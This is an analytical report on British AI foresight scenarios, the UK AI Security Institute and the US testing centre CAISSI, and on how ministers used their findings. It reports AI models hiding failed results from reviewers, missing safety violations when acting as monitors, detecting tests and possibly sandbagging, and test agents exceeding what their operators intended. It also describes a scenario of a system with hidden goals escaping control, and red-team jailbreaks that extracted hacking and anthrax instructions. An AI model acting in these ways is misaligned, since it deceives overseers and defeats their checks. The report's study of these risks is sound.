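In *Slow Burn*, shortages of computing power and data slow progress after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but employers limit what it may do on its own, and it adds little to economic growth. Job losses are mostly in junior posts.

AI is equally capable in *Open Frontier*, but models that anyone can download and modify nearly match the best commercial ones. Businesses and criminals both benefit from cheap AI. AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

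In the *Augmented Growth* scenario, AI in 2030 matches an average person on most cognitive tasks and completes work that takes an experienced human a month or longer. People still supervise most of this work, partly because of law and custom and partly because computing power is scarce. Allied countries agree on safety standards, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms.

*Transformation Economy* has the same level of AI capability but a very different result. Two American companies supply the leading systems, and employers automate whole jobs. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Lower spending by these workers cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought.

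In the *Take-Off* scenario, AI systems automate AI research and outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China.

A forecast of AI capability alone would not let a finance ministry distinguish *Augmented Growth*, in which wages rise, from *Transformation Economy*, in which tax revenue falls. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI spreads faster, but GO-Science acknowledges that law, public distrust or a shortage of computing power could prevent this.

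### Leaving out British policy

GO-Science left new UK government action out of all the scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against them. For example, officials could test a rule that a person must approve any software an AI agent writes for a hospital. The rule might work in *Slow Burn*, where AI still needs regular human help. It would do little in *Take-Off*, where people "almost always rubber-stamp AI recommendations they struggle to fully understand". If the scenarios already included an approval rule, officials could not easily tell what difference their own version would make.

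However, the 2025 report itself calls it implausible that a government would do nothing for four years. The assumption is also hard to apply consistently. In *Augmented Growth*, the EU and the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have agreed on safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so its government has presumably done something. Patients in the same scenario benefit from transformed public services, which would require decisions by the health ministry. An official who uses *Augmented Growth* as a baseline could therefore mistake a benefit that depends on British policy for one that would happen without it.

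Leaving out policy also made the first set gloomy. GO-Science excluded any largely favourable future because experts thought a good outcome would require government action. It then commissioned a small public consultation based on the five scenarios. Participants ranked safety above other factors such as capability, and found risks easier to picture than opportunities. Reading five troubling scenarios may well have influenced their answers. The 2026 set partly corrects the gloomy balance by adding *Augmented Growth*.

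GO-Science also suggests working backwards from a desired future, which it calls backcasting. Officials describe the AI future they want in 2030, list the steps that would lead to it, and sort them into those Britain controls and those it can only influence. This brings policy back into the analysis, but the result depends on which future the officials prefer, and that is a political choice.

### How the health department used the scenarios

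GO-Science says that the scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely. Its 2026 report describes one case in detail, at the Department of Health and Social Care.

The department treated highly capable AI as a certainty and reasoned that the strategic question was how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from it. It then restated the other uncertainties in its own terms. "Access" became whether the health system would have the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and "global cooperation" became whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it. The team chose *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, extended each further into the future, and examined the effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equity.

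Staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and others to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them. They coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and revised the stories. This work is part of the translation step. The case study describes the process but doesn't identify any policy that the department changed as a result, so the clearest benefit is what Weiss called conceptual use.

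By dropping *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, the department left out two risks. In *Slow Burn*, a health service spends heavily on AI and gains little. In *Open Frontier*, cheap, downloadable models help criminals run long hacking campaigns, which matters a great deal to a hospital. *Take-Off* also includes severe security problems, but they come mainly from a powerful system that escapes control, so they would need different defences.

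The department had in effect set the probability of slow progress close to zero. It may have been right, but another department could just as reasonably plan around *Slow Burn*. GO-Science wants the scenarios to be a common baseline across government, which is hard to achieve if each department decides privately which ones to take seriously.

### Leaving out probabilities

The 2026 report says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. It justifies using scenarios by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty. Insurers can use past cases to calculate the odds of a risk such as a house fire. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, and more data will not settle the odds. In that situation, a policy that works tolerably in all five scenarios is safer than one that works best in the most likely scenario.

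There are also practical reasons not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. If GO-Science gave one scenario a 50% probability, busy officials might plan for that one and ignore the rest, which would defeat the purpose of testing policies against unlikely events. Most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, so a probability published in 2023 could have misled every department that used it until the next edition.

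But a minister with a limited budget needs some idea of the odds. Suppose a £20 million backup system would save hospitals £200 million if attacks of the *Open Frontier* kind occurred, and nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if

probability of the attacks > cost / loss avoided = 20 / 200 = 10%.

Stress-testing would show that the system helps in some futures and not in others, which the ministry probably already knew. A rough probability would help more, even if experts disagreed. If their estimates ran from 15% to 40%, the purchase would be justified at any of them. If they ran from 5% to 20%, the ministry would know that the disagreement mattered and that further research could be worth paying for.

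The report still makes judgements of likelihood without giving numbers. GO-Science ruled out implausible combinations, and it says that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the market. Calling one trajectory "continued" also encourages readers to treat it as the default. They may count the scenarios and conclude that slow progress has a two-in-five chance, although the experts who voted in 2023 were choosing for variety.

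The lack of probabilities also makes it harder to downgrade a scenario that events contradict. The lowest capability level in the first set of scenarios was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026, GO-Science was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little help, so AI had passed that level four years before 2030.

The second set may be going out of date just as fast. In its slow trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take a person days, after a slowdown that begins only after 2028. METR's time horizon had already passed three working days by November 2026, and even the slower of the earlier projections has it reaching a month of work before the slowdown starts. Reliable performance in a real office will come later than METR's figures suggest, but the software skills in the slow trajectory now look too weak for 2030. The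 limits it describes on open-ended work and judgement are more useful.

The report's figures for the speed of progress also conflict. The introduction gives time horizons of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the time horizon would have grown from four minutes to about 40 minutes over those 23 months. A department that planned with the annex's rate would badly underestimate what AI could soon do.

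GO-Science could add probabilities without changing the stories by having forecasters estimate the features that distinguish the scenarios. Odds for the five scenarios that added up to 100% would make little sense, because GO-Science says the real future will mix elements of several. In *Transformation Economy*, downloadable models are about 18 months behind the best commercial ones, while in *Open Frontier* the gap has narrowed significantly. The government's own forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar could estimate the probability that the gap will be under six months at the end of 2028. GO-Science already tells departments to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching. The health department could start with that gap, and bring forward its spending on hospital security if the probability rose.

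## The UK AI Security Institute

GO-Science describes possible futures for AI but does not test AI systems. The government leaves testing to AISI, whose staff run experiments on frontier models, often before the companies release them. Because AISI's staff make their own measurements, they already know how a token limit affects a score, while parliaments and intelligence agencies mostly have to interpret measurements made by others.

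During 2026, ministers used AISI's results in a letter to businesses, a statement to Parliament and the prime minister's evidence to a committee. It is much harder to establish what ministers would have done without those results.

### From a taskforce to an institute

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the government's first team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, to April 2023. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that built on the taskforce.

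The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The OECD's analysts say this broadened its mandate, adding threats such as AI-enabled hacking to its original work on safety. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director at the time, instead described the new remit as "clearer, more focused" in *Our 2025 year in review*.

AISI now has more than 100 technical experts, recruited from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In May 2026 the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI. Leung therefore knew both how AISI ran its tests and which decisions were coming up in Downing Street, a combination few ministries have in one person.

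The government exempted AISI from the usual limits on civil service pay, and staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. This is still low for the industry, and The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

Some AISI staff call their job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. This is a weakness if Cohen and Levinthal are right that newcomers are slow to learn how an organisation works, because a researcher may leave just after learning what a ministry needs. AISI keeps its test suites and software tools, such as Inspect, when staff leave.

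The government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure is a total, but even spread over six years, it would give AISI about eight times as much each year. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI will receive only part of that money.

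### The move to the Cabinet Office

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one, in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. On 30 November, AISI's website footer still listed the old department as its parent.

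AISI is now closer to the people with authority to act on its findings. It works for the department that serves the prime minister, and Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet. The American intelligence agencies' prediction market, by contrast, failed largely because it had no senior customer.

The Institute for Government nevertheless called the break-up a mistake, because it split the old department's work among three departments with wider briefs and left their responsibilities unclear. AISI has to get its findings about hospitals or schools to departments it doesn't belong to, and coordination between departments may now be harder. Being close to the prime minister could also make it harder for AISI to publish results that embarrass the government.

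### Access that others can withdraw

Companies voluntarily let AISI test models before release. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with AISI, and a partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint research. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models.

The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In early September AISI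 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this was "because they're American companies".

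On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access, after talks with the United States. Asked whether the deal would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The uncertainty had lasted about a month. At the latest growth rate estimated by METR, time horizons grow by nearly a quarter in that time, so a short interruption does limited damage. A long one would leave AISI's staff able to measure frontier models but without current models to test.

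### What AISI produces

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, is AISI's main publication for a general audience. It draws on two years of tests, and AISI has now examined more than 30 models. According to the report, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. Ministers can grasp comparisons with human careers more easily than time horizons, though "expert-level" test tasks are still more clearly defined than an expert's job.

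AISI does much of its testing for the AI companies themselves. Its red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. In another test, which reporters watched, the team used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. AISI gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

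For cybersecurity, AISI divides the work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks. AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC writes the advice that organisations follow. The NCSC has published advice on using AI to find software flaws and, in August 2026, on deploying AI agents securely. Narayan has said that AISI will supply evidence if the government changes the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC wrote for checking the defences of essential services. Revising the framework is probably the best way for AISI's evidence to reach hospitals, because their managers are more likely to read a revision to a framework they already use than a new report. American cities likewise kept more of the changes they made to existing letters.

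In October the two bodies also began working out how the government should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than those the government is designed to handle.

AISI also briefs national security officials in private and runs exercises in which departments practise responding to new AI capabilities. It shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is sensible when a finding would show criminals how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it also prevents MPs and outside researchers from judging some of the work that may matter most.

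In the summer of 2026, agents that AISI was testing took actions its staff had not intended. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Narayan told Parliament that AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and that it was tightening internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. Narayan also said that existing good practice, as advised by the NCSC, would almost certainly have prevented all the summer's incidents. This is awkward for AISI, because it works with the NCSC and Britain is offering AISI's expertise to other countries. It also suggests that technical knowledge in one part of government doesn't spread automatically, even between close partners.

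### "Doubled every five months"

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* used that figure a month later. In February 2026 staff re-estimated the doubling time internally at 4.7 months. They published the new figure in May, and Narayan gave it to Parliament, rounded to five months, in a written statement on 7 September.

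The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how staff made the estimate. They used tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. Staff then calculated each model's 80% time horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

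Leaving out any one model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models had nearly exhausted them. Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that AISI tested, completed all six on every attempt. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Staff wrote that their curve was "not a future prediction".

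An official who relied on the December report's eight-month doubling time would have expected models to handle tasks about 2.8 times as long after a year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks would be almost six times as long. AISI had the faster estimate in February, so for roughly three months the latest public figure was one its own staff had replaced. A quarterly note with a provisional number would have removed most of that delay.

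Narayan's statement described the past trend without extending it into the future. In that respect, it was more careful than many public uses of METR's chart.

The statement then listed what the government was doing, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, and £210 million to improve the cybersecurity of public services. The government had already committed the £115 million in its Defence Investment Plan, so the statement can't have caused that spending.

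The finding also justifies some of these measures better than others. AISI had measured how skilled models are at hacking, and its results are a good reason to strengthen hospital networks. The summer's incidents were failures of control, in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. A doubling time for hacking skill is little help in predicting how often that will happen, so the incidents are much more likely than the trend to have prompted the response programme.

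Another AISI result reached ministers much sooner. On 15 April 2026, no more than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the science secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told businesses that serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals and that this was changing.

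Here the ministers turned a test result into a warning with a clear audience. This was also a visible example of what Weiss called conceptual use, since the test was evidence for a new way of seeing the threat. AISI mainly added credibility. Anthropic had already said that Mythos could find flaws in every major operating system, but ministers might have hesitated to repeat a company's description of its own product. AISI's test let them cite the government's own scientists.

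### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter that addressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

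*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind that judgement. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures show a steep rise but are hard to project. A share that grows from 1% to 26% in six months doubles about every five or six weeks, and at that rate it would pass 100% before the end of the year. OpenAI's figure puts a value on how much its staff used the agents, so it doesn't measure how much the agents discovered.

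The directors wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. They reported AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. The model had hidden failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review transcripts of AI behaviour, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of them. When it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, it missed them in 51%. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested.

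These findings support the directors' main argument. If companies hand more research to AI, people will have less time to check each step, and companies will rely more on models to review other models' work. But a reviewer model that misses violations more often when it has more to read could weaken oversight as the need for it grows. The directors concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain".

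The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees, and read out the directors' conclusion, including the words about uncertainty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) was a little less careful. It said that the world "could be approaching" AI development without people, but it left out the directors' words about uncertainty and also quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham had AISI publish the letter the same afternoon, so the full wording was available.

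Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, with the prime minister in the chair, and called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
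- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The directors say nobody knows how to guarantee what the first guardrail requires. A compact based on a literal reading of their letter would have to specify what companies may not build until better methods exist, and Burnham did not propose such limits. The other guardrails are easier to turn into rules. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

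### How much influence did AISI have?

Ministers mentioned each of these results, which is good evidence for the first two of the four steps and some evidence for the third. It is weaker evidence that AISI changed a decision, because ministers also had other reasons to act each time.

| AISI's result | Where ministers used it | Time between | Other reasons to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos test | Open letter to businesses, April | Two weeks or less | Anthropic's own account of Mythos |
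| Doubling time for cyber tasks | Written statement, September | About four months after publication | The summer's incidents, and a committee chair's questions three days earlier |
| Directors' letter | Evidence to the Liaison Committee, November | One day | A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and talks with company leaders |

Much of the policy predates the November letter, although the letter looks the most influential because the prime minister quoted it and made announcements on the same day. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) had already said that AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency and that AISI would help to shape technical standards. The Commons business committee had called for incident reporting and independent checks on 18 November. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google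 DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and the work and pensions ministry had suffered a cyber attack, probably with AI tools, the previous week. That attack explains Burnham's promise to review the cyber defences of every department much better than the letter does.

A day is also very little time to design a cabinet committee, so Burnham had probably settled on it before reading the final text. The letter may have served partly to explain publicly a position that private AISI briefings had already influenced. In that case, its publication would be symbolic use and the briefings would be the real influence. The published record can't confirm or rule this out, because outsiders can't see the briefings.

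Better evidence would come from decisions that depend on a particular number. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. If it brings spending forward because AI hacking skill is doubling every five months instead of every eight, or sets a date for revising its assumptions, AISI's measurement will have had an identifiable effect. The minutes of the new cabinet committee could show whether ministers asked what would happen if AISI's estimate were wrong, but the government is unlikely to publish them soon.

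### No power to insist

In May 2026, an MP raised the most common objection with Narayan, that relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. Narayan replied that existing rules already apply to AI at the point of use, and that the government had taken new powers over illegal content from chatbots (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for going further because Labour's promise of binding rules rested largely on capabilities that were hypothetical in 2024 and that models such as Mythos now have.

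Narayan's own September statement weakens the defence based on point of use. All the incidents it described happened during testing or development, before the systems were in ordinary use, so rules for the hospital or bank that uses a model would not have applied to those incidents.

In the October speech, Narayan compared the government's task with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so Parliament appointed four inspectors. The comparison supports building expertise, as AISI has, but it is incomplete because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI's staff need an invitation. The US Office of Technology Assessment had the opposite problem. Its board could issue subpoenas, but the law barred the office from operating laboratories.

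AISI's defenders can reply that companies cooperate with it because it isn't a regulator. Engineers may be more willing to show weak points to people who will help fix them than to people who could fine their employer. Beaumont argues that developers keep working with AISI because its tests are rigorous. This was plausible while access depended only on the companies. In September 2026 access also depended on the White House, and the quality of AISI's tests did not protect that access.

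A British law might not have solved that problem either. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The requirement would work for most commercial models, because their makers want British customers, but it would have little effect on the most dangerous ones, which companies may offer only in their own country. For those, Britain would need an agreement with the United States that lasts through changes in American policy.

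### Testers and the companies they test

AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests, and some of its staff will go back to them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's co-founder and chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. Ignoring any new shares, a £10,000 stake at the earlier value would have grown to more than £2 million.

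Moves from government to AI companies have drawn more criticism. Sunak, who created AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time, noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah called Matt Clifford's two roles, at Anthropic and as chair of ARIA, "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would keep commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him withdraw from particular decisions.

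Neither case involved AISI's testers, but both raise a question that applies to them. Selling shares removes one financial interest, but a tester who hopes to join a company later still has a reason to go easy on its models. AISI reports finding serious gaps in every leading model, and nothing published suggests that it has softened a result. However, many findings are private, so outsiders have only partial evidence either way.

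A ban on former company staff would deprive AISI of too much of the knowledge that makes it useful, because few people without that experience can run a demanding evaluation. Narrower rules would address most of the risk. AISI could publish who has withdrawn from which tests, and require a waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have recently evaluated. It would probably have to pay people during the wait, but the cost would be small compared with its budget.

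### Tests of an earlier model

A test before release examines one version of a model, but companies keep improving it. After AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model. That version was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. An official relying on the earlier results would have been out of date, even though no new product had appeared.

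Testing a model shortly before release can also be too late. If AI was already leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, the company was using the models that did that work, whether or not it had released them. An agent that escapes a company's control during development can do harm before a test scheduled for the month of release. AISI can examine models earlier only if companies agree.

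AISI staff acknowledge other limits in their tests. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and staff are now adding defences and building harder networks. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models succeeded so often that staff could not calculate a time horizon.

The hardest problem is that models may behave differently when they detect a test. AISI has been experimenting with ways to catch "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs, so its good behaviour in those runs is weak evidence that it would behave well in real use. A dangerous result is stronger evidence, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can. Until sandbagging can be detected reliably, officials should give AISI's alarming results more weight than its reassuring ones.

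## The US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023, the year AISI began, and its name has changed twice since. Its testers do similar work to AISI's and sometimes work alongside them. But CAISSI has about an eighth of AISI's budget, no dedicated legislation and, as of November 2026, no permanent director.

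### Three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with $10 million, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK's AISI.

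Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, according to AI CERTs. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a narrower focus on security risks and international standards. In autumn 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), and CAISI became CAISSI.

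NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's official tasks, which include testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Because the same office tests American models and argues for lighter rules on the companies that make them, a foreign ministry has some reason to discount its reassurances about those models.

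The centre still receives $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes it as tiny and mentions departures but gives no staff count. At the $225,000 per work-year that OTA's last budget implies in today's dollars, $10 million would pay for at most roughly 44 people, with nothing left for computing. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical experts.

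### Two directors and an acting one

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then replaced Burns within days. The only reason Mitchell (2026) quotes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* is that the department wanted to go in another direction. Mitchell describes Burns as still going through onboarding. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that the new director had worked for Anthropic.

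If the Post is right, the centre has a recruitment problem. Few people can run a demanding evaluation of a frontier model, and many of them learned to do it at a handful of companies. AISI's critics worry that its testers are too close to those companies, while the White House seems to have objected to one company in particular.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as CAISSI's acting director while continuing to run NIST. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press found the post still empty 16 weeks later.

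Testing continued during these changes. Executive Gov reported in May that the centre had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff test the companies' models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do without first getting round its refusals.

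### The June order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the most sensitive testing to agencies other than CAISSI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking skills. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and CAISSI's remit covers unclassified evaluations.

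Developers can volunteer to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Thirty days is enough for a serious test, since METR's usual process takes at least one to two weeks.

The threshold is harder to judge from outside. A model's score on hacking tests depends heavily on the token limit, so whoever sets that limit will help decide which models the government covers. It makes sense to classify the test questions, because developers could train on them and criminals could learn from them. But the NSA could publish the token limit without revealing the questions.

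The White House has been secretive about the arrangements too. It finished the voluntary framework for companies in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration still withheld the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

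### Which reports stopped

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who tests the strongest models and how much the public sees. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

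NIST lists three assessments of models released after the order. Two cover models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the third, done with AISI, covers Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISSI has also published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

All three assessments concern Chinese models. The only reports on the same list devoted to American models are two joint tests with AISI from before the 2025 conversion, so the government's public testing of American models seems to have stopped well before the June order. The newer reports still include American models for comparison with the Chinese ones.

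The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. In 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites reports that the latest evaluations leave out this examination.

In a letter dated 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the removal of both directors, the blocked reports and the disappearance of documents about testing agreements with companies. The Associated Press says Congress began asking questions that month, but Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had already asked the administration in a letter on 26 June to let the centre publish as much as possible. Budd argued that its reports helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd addressed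 the letter to two White House officials and only copied in Lutnick, who was formally in charge of the centre.

### What the testers can still do

The centre's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The testers judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind leading American models.

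These lags are calculated from scores on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. Most ministers would find a lag in months easier to use in planning than a gap in points.

A hospital, for example, could treat the four-month lag in hacking skill as the time it has to prepare after a leading American model gains a new ability. By then criminals may be able to download and run a similar model, and NIST (2026) warns that anyone running an open-weight model can get round its safeguards. If the hospital needs a year to replace its old equipment, it would need to start before the downloadable version appears. The lag is an estimate for one model, though, and differs by subject.

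The centre also works with companies on new tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it announced with the centre in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, a subject the government chose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

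The result suggests that companies should improve how their models decide when to refuse. It doesn't show whether a novice could use a chatbot to make a chemical weapon, because that depends on what people manage to do with the answers. The help a model gives beyond what someone could do without it is usually called "uplift". NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring uplift.

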